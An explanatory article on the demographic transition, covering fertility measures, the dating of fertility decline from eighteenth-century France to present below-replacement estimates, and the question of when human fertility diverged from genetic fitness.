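# The demographic transition and when human fertility diverged from genetic fitness

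## What is the demographic transition, and what would count as diverging from genetic fitness?

The demographic transition is the shift of a population from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates began to fall in north-western Europe in the late eighteenth century, and almost every country has since gone through at least part of the transition. Fertility decline, the fall in births per woman, interests biologists as well as demographers because human births fell while food, wealth and child survival were improving, whereas other animals tend to have more young when they have more food.

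Many writers treat the demographic transition as the point when human behaviour diverged from genetic fitness, meaning success in passing on genes relative to others in the population. Some also cite it in arguments about AI, as a precedent for a trained system pursuing something other than what its training selected for. The divergence is hard to date without first deciding what to count. A woman who bears six children and loses four has no more surviving children than one who bears two and raises both.

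### From high rates to low ones

The standard account has four stages. Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) give a typical version in *Understanding variation in human fertility*. In the first stage, death and birth rates are both high, and the population stays small and steady. In the second, death rates fall as health care and sanitation improve, but women keep having as many children as before, so the population grows. In the third, birth rates fall, but the population still grows quickly because births outnumber deaths. In the fourth, both rates are low and growth tapers off. Some demographers add a fifth stage for countries where deaths have come to outnumber births.

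Sear and colleagues point out that demographic transition theory describes a sequence of events but offers no causal theory to explain it. Real populations also depart from the pattern. Birth rates in rich countries surged for decades after the Second World War before dropping below replacement, and in parts of sub-Saharan Africa the decline has stalled partway.

A version of the transition that tracks surviving children is more useful for thinking about fitness. Malani and Jacob (2024), in *A New Measure of Surviving Children that Sheds Light on Long-term Trends*, match the four stages to the number of children per woman who survive to adulthood, which is steady, then rises, then falls, then is steady again. On this account, better survival has already raised that number when fertility starts to decline, so births can fall considerably before families have fewer grown children than they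 did at the outset.

### Counting births and counting daughters

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived to fifty and, at each age, gave birth at the rate recorded for women of that age in a given year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's births per woman at each age from 15 to 49. Because the rate doesn't follow real women through their lives, it drops temporarily when they put off having children for a few years, even if they all have the same number in the end. It also leaves out deaths among women before fifty and among their children, so a baby who dies in its first week counts as much as one who grows up to have children.

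The net reproduction rate puts the deaths back. It is the number of daughters a newborn girl will bear on average, after allowing for deaths before and during the childbearing years. In full, it is a sum over ages:

NRR = Σ d(a) × S(a)

Here d(a) is the rate at which women of age a bear daughters, and S(a) is the chance that a newborn girl lives to age a. When the result is one, each generation of women exactly replaces itself. A shortcut comes close enough for most purposes:

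NRR ≈ total fertility rate × share of births that are girls × share of girls who survive to bear children

About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so girls make up 100/205 of births, or 0.488.

Six births per woman is a realistic figure for a population before the transition. Sear and colleagues give an average of 6.1 across 70 "natural-fertility" populations, where couples do not stop at a chosen number of children. Six births include an average of 2.93 girls. If a third of the girls survive to have children of their own, the result is 0.98, or roughly one daughter per woman. A population that averaged six births and stayed the same size for centuries must therefore have been losing about two girls in three before they had children.

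Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which the net reproduction rate equals one. With 105 boys born per 100 girls, it is 2.05 divided by the share of girls who survive. If no girl died young, it would be 2.05, hence the familiar figure of about 2.1. If only a third survive, it is 6.15, so the woman with six births was barely replacing herself.

Published figures allow the same calculation for the whole world. *The role of mortality in fertility transition studies* (Skirbekk and Spoorenberg, 2025) counts the children of both sexes who live to reproductive age. It puts the world's peak in 1963, at 5.3 births and 4.1 surviving children per woman, which implies that about 77 per cent survived. For 2023 it gives 2.13 surviving children. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) estimated current fertility at 2.25 births, down from 3.31 in 1990. Dividing 2.13 by 2.25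 implies survival of about 95 per cent. The table treats girls' survival as equal to boys', which is slightly inaccurate but does not change the overall pattern.

| | Births per woman | Share surviving | Daughters per woman | Replacement level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example before the transition | 6.0 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 6.15 |
| World, 1963 | 5.3 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| World, about 2023 | 2.25 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 2.17 |

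The value in the last row is so close to one that a small error in recent birth counts would put it below one, and it may already be there. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints an abstract by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who judge that humanity is likely below replacement as of 2026, for the first time.

### Growth was fastest in the middle

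The woman of 1963 in the table bore fewer children than the woman in the pre-transition example, but left twice as many surviving daughters. If a generation takes about 28 years, a population with two surviving daughters per woman doubles every 28 years, growing about 2.5 per cent a year once its age structure has settled. One daughter per woman would give no growth, and today's 1.04 would give a little over 0.1 per cent a year.

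The world's population grew faster in the 1960s than ever before, at a time when fertility decline was long over in some countries and just starting in others. *Demographics of World*, from Statistics Times, gives 2.49 billion people in 1950 and about 8.3 billion in 2026. Some of that increase is momentum, because a population with many young women keeps growing for decades even if each of them has only two children. Population growth is therefore weak evidence of how many descendants each person is leaving. Daughters per woman is a better measure, and it was also higher in 1963 than in 1950. Skirbekk and Spoorenberg estimate that women had 3.36 surviving children in 1950.

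How much of the later fall in births was a real loss of surviving children? Malani and Jacob answer with a piece of accounting. Surviving children per woman are roughly births multiplied by the chance of survival, so for small changes

% change in births = % change in surviving children − % change in survival

If survival rises by 10 per cent and births fall by 10 per cent, the number of surviving children hardly changes, so the whole fall in births has offset the fall in deaths. Applying this to 165 countries from 1950 to 2019, they find that 36 per cent of the world's fall in births offset better survival in this way. The other 63 per cent reduced the number of surviving children (the figures do not quite sum to 100). Until about 1990 the falls in births mostly kept the number of surviving children steady, and since then they have mostly reduced it. In sub-Saharan Africa births fell by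 less than survival improved, so the average woman had more surviving children at the end of the period than at the start.

This is an accounting exercise, as Malani and Jacob say, and it doesn't show whether parents had fewer births because more of their children lived. But it does show that a drop in the total fertility rate is not necessarily a drop in reproductive success. In Angola, for example, Skirbekk and Spoorenberg's figures put the population at less than one and a half times its 1950 size when births per woman peaked, and at more than five times that size when surviving children per woman peaked.

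### Fitness is a comparison

Sear and colleagues define evolutionary fitness as genetic representation in future generations. Inclusive fitness also counts kin. Mace (2014), in *When not to have another baby*, describes it as the number of relatives a person produces, weighted by how closely they are related. By this measure, a woman whose help saves the lives of two nephews has done as much for her genes as if she had raised one more child of her own.

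Natural selection depends on how many surviving children people have relative to others in their population, rather than on the absolute number. Suppose half of a population carries one variant of a gene and leaves three surviving children each, while the other half carries a different variant and leaves two. Ignoring the complications of who mates with whom, the first variant goes from 50 to 60 per cent of the population in a generation. The same happens if every family doubles, to six and four, or halves, to an average of 1.5 and one, although in the last case the population shrinks.

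So if births fell by the same proportion in every family, nobody's genes would gain or lose ground, however few children were born. Likewise, fast population growth does not show that people are leaving as many descendants as they could. A couple who raise two children today are competing genetically with neighbours who raise four in the same conditions, not with a peasant family in 1700. Divergence therefore means people having fewer long-run descendants *than their circumstances would allow*. If a couple could have left more, any inherited tendency to leave more would spread at the expense of their genes.

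More births do not always mean more descendants. Mace brings up the "Darwinian demon", an imaginary creature that breeds at the maximum rate. A real one would fail because each birth strains the mother, and brothers and sisters compete for what their parents can give. In a made-up example, eight births with a one-in-four chance of survival leave two adults on average, while five births with an even chance leave two and a half. Wealth can have the same effect as survival. Sear and colleagues cite Mace's earlier model of the Gabbra, herders in northern Kenya whose sons need property to marry, since the groom's family must pay the bride's. In the model, parents who have as many children as possible do not end up with the most long-run descendants, so counting births alone would underrate couples who increase their fitness by having fewer.

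### Desires that used to be enough

People can achieve genetic fitness without wanting it. Mace suggests that humans may have evolved predispositions to have sex, have children, secure plenty of food, and keep themselves and their children out of danger. Each is a proxy motive, a desire for something other than genetic fitness that led people to reproduce in past conditions.

The desire for sex is the clearest example. It leads to pregnancies in couples without reliable contraception, whether or not they are thinking about descendants, but contraception can stop the births without weakening the desire. The pursuit of status can also stop leading to children, though less directly. Sear and colleagues report that richer men and women tend to have more children in high-fertility societies, so pursuing wealth there is in effect pursuing descendants. Where status comes from long schooling and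 a career, pursuing it takes up years in which a person might have had a family.

Even a wish for children can stop favoring genetic fitness when more children survive. Suppose parents want two living children and would be content with that. At the pre-transition survival rates in the example, they need six births for that, so they may spend most of their fertile years reproducing nearly as fast as they can. At today's rates, the same parents need only two or three births, and they stop at two children when they might have raised five or six.

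The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan built a fuller model in 1996, which Sear and colleagues summarise. In it, parents have an evolved sense of when further investment in a child stops being worthwhile. Among foragers and small-scale farmers that point comes early, because parents can do only so much to make a child a more productive adult. In a wage economy, education moves that point much later. Parents with the same psychology therefore invest more in each child and have fewer children than would maximise their fitness. Biologists use the terms mismatch and evolutionary lag for this kind of failure, in which the environment has changed faster than selection could follow. Mace adds a caution, relevant to most such explanations, that theory gives little guidance on how people will behave in a setting that is new in evolutionary terms. Researchers therefore have to look closely at how people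 actually learn and decide.

The fertility decline puzzled evolutionary researchers because their theory led them to expect that people in better conditions would have more descendants, yet the people in the best conditions often had the fewest children. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. The evidence he reviewed showed that in modern urban societies fertility fell as wealth, success and measured aptitude rose. The exceptions, which sociobiologists liked to cite, were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining's evidence bears on fitness more directly than any national average because it compares people living in the same society at the same time.

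Sear and colleagues recount that in 1998 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder grouped the proposed explanations into three types. The first is that having few children and investing heavily in each leaves more descendants in the long run. The second is that small families spread as a cultural habit, whatever their effect on fitness. The third is that human psychology is poorly matched to modern conditions, as in Kaplan's model. If the first is correct, fertility may not have diverged from genetic fitness.

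### Three markers of divergence

The simplest marker is a lasting fall in births per woman. Demographers have the best records for it, and it usually gives the earliest date of any marker available in national statistics. But it is a poor sign of lost fitness because it doesn't account for child survival. A mother who has four children instead of six would be counted as less fit, even if all four survive and only two of the six would have.

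A fall in surviving children per woman is a better sign of divergence than a fall in births, and it can come much later. Skirbekk and Spoorenberg find that births and surviving children per woman both began to fall in 1963 for the world as a whole, but regions differ widely. In Middle Africa, births peaked in 1987, while surviving children had not begun to fall by 2023. Surviving children had also not begun to fall in seven countries, including Angola, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which together have about 3 per cent of the world's people.

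The European evidence is less clear. Malani and Jacob find that before the First World War surviving children stayed between two and three per woman, even in countries where births were already well into their decline. They call this remarkably constant, and it is compared with births, which fell from as many as five per woman to about two. But on their measure two surviving children per woman is replacement, while three means the population grows by half every generation, so a real drop in reproductive success could have occurred within that range. They also had to estimate European fertility from total births, without mothers' ages. Any date for the European divergence based on surviving children is therefore likely to have a wide margin of error.

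Counting surviving children doesn't fully measure divergence as defined, because it compares people with their grandparents rather than with what they could have done. If wages double and couples keep raising two children each, the count doesn't change, even though a couple who raised four on the same wages would out-reproduce them. The count can also suggest divergence where there is none, because parents who raise two well-provided children may end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who raise four poor ones.

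The marker that matches fitness is a fall in the number of long-run descendants below what circumstances allow. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires records spanning several generations and a way to judge how a family would have fared with more children. Researchers have now assembled such records for a few populations.

The date of the divergence does not have to fall after the other two dates. If having fewer children led to at least as many grandchildren for a while, the divergence began only when that stopped being true, perhaps long after births first fell. It could also have begun before the transition. Sear and colleagues note that in the few high-fertility populations where researchers directly tested how family size relates to fitness, the women with the most children had the highest fitness. This suggests that most other women were already having fewer children than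 would have maximized their fitness. Alternatively, those women may have been in poorer health or had fewer resources, and had as many children as they could support. For example, a woman who had five children might have lost two of them if she had tried for eight.

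## When and where did births fall?

Births per woman began a lasting fall in France in the second half of the eighteenth century and in the United States in the nineteenth. Most of the rest of Europe followed between about 1870 and 1920, much of Asia and Latin America from the 1960s, and most of sub-Saharan Africa from the 1980s or later. Demographers agree on this order but less on the exact dates, because a slow fall has no obvious first year and different measures can date its start decades apart.

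### France and the United States

France's crude birth rate was about 40 births a year per thousand people in the mid-eighteenth century. It fell to about 33 soon after 1800, about 26 by the 1850s, and between 21 and 22 by 1900. Over the same period, births per woman fell from between five and six to fewer than three. The demographer Louis Henry and his colleagues reconstructed the early national totals largely from parish registers, and these show a clear fall only from around the Revolution of 1789. The economist Guillaume Blanc, using family trees compiled by amateur genealogists, dates the start of the fall to the 1760s.

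Either date puts France about a century ahead of its neighbours. Between the censuses of 1801 and 1911, France's population grew from about 27 million to 39 million, while Great Britain's grew from 10.5 million to nearly 41 million, even though Britain sent far more emigrants overseas. France was not richer than Britain, nor were its children much more likely to survive, and historians still argue over why its births fell first. A leading explanation is that the Church was losing influence over French couples.

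American births fell from a higher starting level. According to Bailey and Hershbein (2015), women who reached childbearing age around 1800 had seven to eight live births on average, and by 1930 the number was between two and three. The historian J. David Hacker argued in 2003 that the decline in the first half of the nineteenth century came mostly from white Americans marrying later. In his account, couples began the long reduction in births within marriage only around the middle of the century. If he is right, births per married couple began to fall perhaps forty years after births per woman.

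### The Princeton project

The Princeton European Fertility Project, the largest attempt to establish when European fertility declined, was designed around that distinction between marriage and births within marriage. The demographer Ansley Coale started the project in 1963, and he and Susan Watkins edited its 1986 summary volume, *The Decline of Fertility in Europe*. The researchers collected census and birth records for about 600 provinces, including French départements, English counties and Swiss cantons. Most of the series begin in the second half of the nineteenth century.

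To compare provinces whose women differed in age, the project needed a common yardstick. It chose the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose married women had some of the highest birth rates ever reliably recorded. At Hutterite rates, a woman married from 20 to 50 would have about eleven children. The index of marital fertility is the number of births that a province's married women had, divided by the number they would have had at Hutterite rates:

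I_g = births to married women / Σ m(a) × h(a)

Here m(a) is the number of married women of age a, and h(a) is the Hutterite birth rate at that age. A second index measures how much of the potential childbearing in a province takes place within marriage:

I_m = Σ m(a) × h(a) / Σ w(a) × h(a)

where w(a) is the number of all women of age a, married or not. When few births occur outside marriage, multiplying the two gives the province's overall fertility on the same scale.

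Separating the two indices matters because they can move in opposite directions. In a made-up province, a marital fertility index of 0.75 and a marriage index of 0.45 give overall fertility of 0.34. Couples then start limiting births, and marital fertility falls to 0.60. Meanwhile people start marrying younger, and the marriage index rises to 0.55. Overall fertility is now 0.33, so someone looking only at births per woman would miss the change in how couples behaved. Western Europeans had long held births down by marrying late or not at all. The project's researchers wanted to know when married couples started limiting themselves to a chosen number of children, which they took to be a new kind of behaviour.

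Marital fertility had always fluctuated slightly with harvests, epidemics and wars, so the project dated the start of each province's decline to the point where the index had fallen 10 per cent below its earlier level and never returned to it. By this rule, more than half of the provinces outside France began their decline between 1890 and 1920. *Lessons from the Past*, by the project demographers John Knodel and Etienne van de Walle (1979), dates the start of the national declines to about 1800 in France, 1882 in Belgium, 1890 in Germany, 1892 in England and Wales, 1904 in Norway, 1911 in Italy and 1918 in Spain. Ireland's decline was the last to begin in western Europe, in 1929.

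Knodel and van de Walle found no common level of development at which countries' fertility decline reached 10 per cent. At that point, about 70 per cent of working men in France were in farming, compared with about 15 per cent in England and Wales and more than 70 per cent in Hungary, where the decline started at nearly the same time as in England. About one baby in thirteen died in the first year of life in Norway, compared with more than one in five in Germany. But neighbouring provinces that shared a language often started together, even when their economies differed.

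This was hard to reconcile with the standard account of the transition, in which factories, cities and better health bring births down. If births began to fall in rural Hungary and industrial England within a few years of each other, no threshold of urbanisation or child survival can have set off both declines. The conclusion depends on the project's dates being right and on provinces being a good unit of comparison, and critics have disputed both.

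### What a 10 per cent fall can miss

*The Historical Fertility Transition* (Guinnane 2011) reviews the literature on how fertility in Europe and North America fell from as many as eight children per woman to low levels. Guinnane had earlier helped make the main case against the Princeton European Fertility Project's dating of the decline. In *What Do We Know about the Timing of Fertility Transitions in Europe?* (1994), he, Barbara Okun and James Trussell tested the project's measures on simulated populations in which the true start of the decline was known, and the measures often failed to detect it.

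Because the index averages over all married couples, it can show a decline late. If couples who limit their families have 30 per cent fewer children than the rest, the index will have fallen by 10 per cent only when a third of all couples are limiting theirs. By then the practice might be decades old and well established among groups such as shopkeepers and clerks. The rule is also reliable only if nothing else that affects births within marriage is changing. If mothers wean their babies earlier, they conceive again sooner, and the extra births can hide a growing number of couples who stop having children early. In some provinces the records may begin after the decline did, leaving no earlier level for comparison.

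Demographers have found that births rose just before they fell in several countries, which also makes it harder to say when the decline began. If births per woman rose from 6 to 6.6 and then fell to 5.9, they would be 10 per cent below their peak but close to where they started. Whether the decline had begun would depend on which level we treated as normal.

Provincial averages can also hide local declines in fertility. John Brown and Guinnane (2007), in *Regions and Time in the European Fertility Transition*, argued that the provinces were too large and too mixed. Many had hundreds of thousands of people, spread across market towns, mill villages and remote farms. If a fifth of a province's couples live in a town where marital fertility has fallen by 30 per cent, and nothing has changed in the countryside, the provincial index falls by only 6 per cent and the province is counted as not having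 started its decline. Brown and Guinnane had figures for much smaller districts in Bavaria, where much of the variation in both fertility and economic conditions was within provinces and so could not be detected in the project's data.

That weakens the project's negative finding more than its chronology. An economic cause that strongly affected particular towns and occupations would look weak in provincial averages, so the lack of a common threshold is not good evidence that economic change was unimportant. The order in which births began to fall across countries is more reliable, because an error of ten or twenty years would rearrange Belgium, Germany and England but still leave all three well after France.

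### Fitting a line to two centuries of births

A newer method does without a fixed percentage. Fernández-Villaverde, Guner and Delventhal (2024), in *Demographic Transitions Across Time and Space*, assembled birth and death rates for 186 countries over more than 250 years. They assume that each country's crude birth rate stays around a high level until some year s, falls in a straight line until year e, and then stays around a low level. Between the two dates the expected rate is

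rate(t) = high × (e − t)/(e − s) + low × (t − s)/(e − s)

For every possible pair of dates, a computer finds the high and low levels that fit best, then keeps the pair with the smallest overall error. The same procedure is run separately on death rates, so it does not assume that deaths fell first. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) updated the work and gave dates for six countries.

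| | Births start to fall | Births stop falling | Yearly fall in births per 1,000 people | Deaths start to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1884 | 1939 | 0.36 | 1793 |
| Denmark | 1886 | 1983 | 0.20 | 1834 |
| Brazil | 1956 | 2010 | 0.58 | 1852 |
| Turkey | 1959 | 2009 | 0.61 | 1917 |
| Liberia | 1990 | still falling | 0.51 | 1915 |
| Ethiopia | 1994 | still falling | 0.69 | 1918 |

In all six, deaths fell long before births did, by 42 years in Turkey and 91 in Great Britain. (Outside the two European countries the early death rates are partly projections backwards, so those gaps are approximate.)

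The line-fitting method has births starting to fall in Great Britain eight years before the Princeton date for England and Wales, and in Denmark fourteen years before the Princeton date of 1900. Most of the difference is the time births took to fall by the 10 per cent that the Princeton rule requires. Britain's rate started at about 35 births per thousand people and fell by 0.36 a year, so a 10 per cent drop would have taken about ten years. Denmark's started at about 32 and fell by 0.20 a year, so the same drop would have taken sixteen. The two methods are therefore roughly consistent, but the Princeton rule dates the start later wherever the decline was slow.

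Crude birth rates depend on how many people are of childbearing age, so a country's rate can fall because its population is ageing, even if each woman has as many children as before. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner accept this weakness in exchange for a much longer record. Their method also cannot distinguish later marriage from smaller families, which the Princeton indices were built to do. Because it represents the decline as a straight line, it gives a definite starting date even if the real change was gradual. Like the Princeton project, it therefore misses minority groups who limited births early.

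### The baby boom

The baby boom of the mid-twentieth century interrupted the decline in much of the rich world. American births per woman rose from a little over two in the late 1930s to about 3.7 in 1957, then fell to about 1.7 in 1976. Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, notes that increases in birth rates have been rare in recent history and mostly came as a slump or a war ended, as in the United States in 1939 and in almost every combatant country in 1945.

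Births postponed during the Depression and the war can explain only part of the baby boom. Sweden stayed out of the war, yet its births per woman rose from about 1.7 in the mid-1930s to 2.6 in 1945. Women also had more children over their lifetimes. American women born around 1910 had between two and two and a half children, while those born in the early 1930s had a little over three. Postponement alone would have shifted births between years without changing these lifetime totals.

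Even at its 1957 peak, fertility during the baby boom was only about half its 1800 level, and Goldin reports that birth rates in both the United States and Europe have been below replacement since the mid-1970s. The boom looks larger when measured in surviving children. Nearly all the babies of 1957 grew up, so 3.7 births per woman meant almost 1.8 surviving daughters, compared with about one in the example of a stationary pre-transition population. People raising families in the 1950s were leaving far more surviving children than their own parents had, even though they lived in a rich and urban society. Vining's exceptions to the rule that successful people have fewer children also come from those years.

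The baby boom makes it harder to say when a decline ended. In the table, Great Britain's decline ends in 1939, so the method counts the boom as a temporary rise within the low plateau that followed. Denmark's fitted line continues through the boom to 1983. The two countries' histories differed less than those end dates suggest.

### Later declines were faster

In the 1950s, while rich countries were having their baby boom, women in most of Asia, Africa and Latin America typically had six to seven births and used little contraception, according to N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the global south*. Births have since fallen below three per woman in most of Asia, North Africa and Latin America.

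Births per woman fell early in Japan, from about 4.5 in 1947 to about 2 in 1957. In China, they fell from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, mostly before the one-child policy. In Mexico, a woman could expect about seven children in 1970, around two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. The earlier decline in the United States, from seven or eight births per woman to between two and three, took about 130 years.

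Fertility began to fall last in sub-Saharan Africa, and it is still highest there. The region's average was close to seven births per woman around 1980 and is now a little over four. In Kenya, where the decline started earlier than in most of the region, fertility fell from about eight in the late 1970s to 3.4 in a 2022 survey. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner warn that African figures rest on sparser data than those for other regions, and that recent surveys suggest fertility in some countries is already lower than the published rates.

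Fernández-Villaverde and Guner find that, across all countries, the later a fertility decline began, the faster it went. Declines that started before 1870 took more than 150 years to finish. Those that started between 1870 and 1900 took about 90 years, those from 1930 to 1960 about 50, and those from 1960 to 1990 about 35. The average for declines that started after 1990 is about ten years, but this is misleading because a decline that began so recently can have finished only if it was exceptionally quick. That average does not include Ethiopia's decline.

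To avoid this problem, they also compared how steeply birth rates fell, which can be measured in countries that have not finished the transition. In a sample of 128 countries, for each year later that the decline began, the birth rate fell faster by 0.003 births per thousand people per year. A century's delay therefore corresponded to a yearly fall that was 0.3 births per thousand steeper, a difference larger than Denmark's rate of decline. The pattern held after allowing for income and the birth rate at the start. But these two factors and the starting date together explained only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries, so a late start is a poor guide to how fast any particular country's birth rate will fall.

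Countries where births began to fall later also started from higher birth rates. The average rate at the start was about 36 per thousand for declines that began between 1900 and 1930, and about 47 for those that began after 1990. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner attribute the low European level to late marriage and the many people who never married. A fall of 20 births per thousand would have left the typical European country of 1910 at 16, but would leave a country starting after 1990 at 27, with its population probably still growing fast.

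Their income figures seem at first to contradict the Princeton finding that fertility declines began at all levels of development. In every group of countries whose decline started before 1990, typical income per person at the start was between about $1,800 and $2,900, in 2011 dollars. It dropped only after 1990, to about $1,400. They infer that a decline in births used to require some minimum level of development. A decline in deaths did not, since deaths began to fall at lower and lower incomes as medical knowledge spread.

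Although the average income at which births began to fall stayed steady, the spread around it widened. Among countries where the decline began between 1870 and 1900, the standard deviation of income was about half the mean. Among those where it began between 1960 and 1990, it was more than one and a half times the mean, so some very poor countries and some very rich ones began in the same few decades. Income per person is also only one part of development, and countries with the same income can differ greatly in schooling, urbanization and infant mortality. The evidence fits a loose link with income, at least until 1990, better than it fits an income threshold that set off the decline in every country that reached it.

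### Below replacement, probably

Birth rates have so far not settled at the low level that ends the standard four-stage account. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that most countries already at or below 2.1 births per woman in 2010 had fallen further by 2023. China fell from 1.69 to 1.00, South Korea from 1.23 to 0.72, Finland from 1.86 to 1.28 and France, where the decline began, from 2.02 to 1.64. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the United States has since reached a record low of 1.6. South Korea's rate, by contrast, has risen slightly, reaching around 0.8 after two years of increases.

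The global average fell from about 5 births per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to Geruso and Spears (2026) in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. The world needs about today's rate to replace itself, so it is now hard to tell whether global fertility is above or below replacement. Two-thirds of people live in countries where the birth rate is below two children for every two adults.

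In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) judge that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, based on a higher replacement threshold and a lower count of births. They circulated the paper in August and issued it through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in September.

The replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman applies to rich countries. Elsewhere more girls die young, and in some countries a smaller share of babies are girls, so the two economists put the global rate at about 2.2.

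The news summary *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026) reports that the UN's central estimate for 2026 is about 2.23 births per woman, just above the replacement threshold. Two economists replaced the UN's numbers with newer national birth statistics where these existed, and arrived at no more than 2.19. Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines were among the countries that had recorded fewer births than the UN expected. The economists also suspect that the UN's figures are too high for parts of Africa.

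Corrections to UN birth figures are large where good records exist. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries registered about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. Fernández-Villaverde, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level*, had earlier compared a UN estimate of 705,000 births in Colombia with the 510,000 that the national statistical agency counted.

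The world has about 132 million births a year, so a shortfall of 1.65 million is about 1.25 per cent of them. Reducing 2.23 by that percentage gives roughly 2.20, which is almost exactly the threshold. The figure falls clearly below the threshold only with further corrections, including those for African countries, where the records are weakest.

The replacement threshold is also uncertain. The earlier table of daughters per woman puts the world's replacement level at 2.17, so a world at 2.19 would still be just above it. Fernández-Villaverde has also given slightly different dates. He estimated 2.18 births per woman for 2024, and in *The Luxury of Children* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay from November, he put the crossing in 2025. He and Norrick say in the paper that the exact year matters little, since the margin of error is wider than the gap. The data support with confidence only that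 world fertility is at replacement and falling.

The fall in births is better established than the crossing. The two economists used a single-factor model on 236 countries and territories from 1950 to 2023. It splits each country's births per woman into a part that follows one worldwide pattern, more strongly in some countries than in others, and a remainder particular to that country. The worldwide part peaked in 1978. The decline now comes from the country trends, of which 219 are downward, and none of those is levelling off. Because the model allows only one shared pattern, a second force acting on many countries with different timing would appear as many separate national trends. The result therefore doesn't prove that births in each of the 219 are falling for reasons particular to that country.

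Many of the steepest recent falls in fertility have been outside rich countries. The paper's figures for 2025 include 0.87 births per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and about 1.5 in Brazil and Mexico. Within countries, births have fallen most among poorer and less educated women, who used to have the largest families. The authors conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and makes it easy to have no children.

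The UN expects a much slower change. In its 2024 revision, which the August paper uses for comparison, it projects that global fertility will fall below replacement in about two decades and that population will peak in 2084 at about 10.3 billion. If current trends continue, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, close to the UN's low scenario. The two forecasts start from fertility rates that differ by only a few hundredths of a child per woman. Most of the 1.3 billion difference comes from different assumptions about the next few decades, particularly about whether births will stop falling in countries already well below replacement.

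## Did any population limit its births before the eighteenth century?

Several populations had fewer children before 1700 than they could have had, but none began a lasting fall in births that spread across a country. North-western Europeans married late, villagers in eastern Japan killed some of their newborns, and the leading families of Geneva began to stop having children while the wives were still fertile. The evidence for Greece and Rome consists mostly of complaints and laws. Economic historians still disagree about whether ordinary married couples in England limited their births at all before 1850.

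### Natural fertility and the signs of stopping

The demographer Louis Henry used the term natural fertility for the fertility of people who do not deliberately control their births. In practice he counted a couple as controlling births only if their behaviour changed with the number of children they already had. A mother who nurses every baby for two years will have fewer children than one who weans at six months, but her fertility is still natural because she does the same after each birth. By this rule, foragers who leave three or four years between births also have natural fertility, even though the long gaps may have helped more of their children survive.

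Henry needed records of individual families to test for control. Parish registers list baptisms, marriages and burials separately, so he and his colleagues copied each entry and linked the entries for each couple. The linked record, called a family reconstitution, shows the wife's age at marriage and at each birth, and which children died.

The most direct sign of stopping is the mother's age at her last birth. Suppose a woman has a child every two and a half years from the age of 23. She will have seven children if she continues until she can no longer conceive, at about 40, but if she stops at four, her last birth comes at 30 or 31. Without stopping, women who marry at 20 and women who marry at 28 should have their last child at about the same age. Desjardins, Bideau and Brunet compared 2,226 first marriages in Québec with 994 in four villages of the French Jura. In Québec the age at last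 birth stayed high throughout, and age at marriage made no difference to it. In the Jura it fell steadily through to the late nineteenth-century generations, who were limiting their families.

Many registers are too incomplete to give an age at last birth for every woman, so Ansley Coale and James Trussell devised an index that needs only birth rates by age:

births at age a = M × n(a) × exp(m × v(a))

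Here n(a) is the natural-fertility rate at age a, and M raises or lowers the rate at all ages by the same proportion. The values v(a) are fixed and fall from zero for women in their early twenties to about −1.04 for women in their late thirties, so m measures how much faster births fall with age than they naturally would. Women in their late thirties have about 35 per cent of the births expected without stopping if m is 1, and about 81 per cent if m is 0.2.

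*Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations* (Clark, Cummins and Curtis, 2020) lists several weaknesses in this index. Henry identified 13 populations as having natural fertility, and later researchers used them as the standard without testing whether couples in them limited births. The index also misses couples who space their births more widely from the wedding onwards, because that lowers M without changing m. Like the Princeton index, it can overlook a large minority of couples who limit their births. In simulations by Barbara Okun, m stayed close to zero even when 40 per cent of couples were effectively limiting their families.

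### Dukes, patricians and Jewish communities

Henry first tried his method on genealogies from Geneva. *"Nouvelles" familles genevoises* (1991), published by Geneva's cantonal statistics office, describes his sample as nineteen families who had joined the city's bourgeoisie, its body of full citizens, before the Reformation. The wives of men born in the first half of the seventeenth century had their last child at about 38 on average. That age fell to about 34 for the wives of men born in the second half of the century, and to about 32 for the generation after that. With births two and a half years apart, stopping six years earlier means two or three fewer children. Most of the men born between 1650 and 1699 had their children between about 1680 and 1740, so the change had only just begun by 1700.

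The French high nobility changed even faster. Louis Henry and Claude Lévy studied the dukes and peers, the highest rank below the royal family. Wives who married before 20 had about six children each if they married between 1650 and 1699, fewer than three if they married between 1700 and 1749, and two if they married later. Women who marry in their teens and have only two children have almost certainly done something to prevent more.

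The Italian demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci collected such cases in 1986 and called them forerunners. Besides Geneva and the French nobility, his list includes aristocrats in Florence and Milan and leading families in Genoa. Italian patricians had long limited the number of heirs by keeping younger sons unmarried and sending daughters to convents, so that the estate passed to one line. Limiting births within marriage served the same purpose, which suggests that these families were matching the number of heirs to their property, although it doesn't explain why they changed methods when they did.

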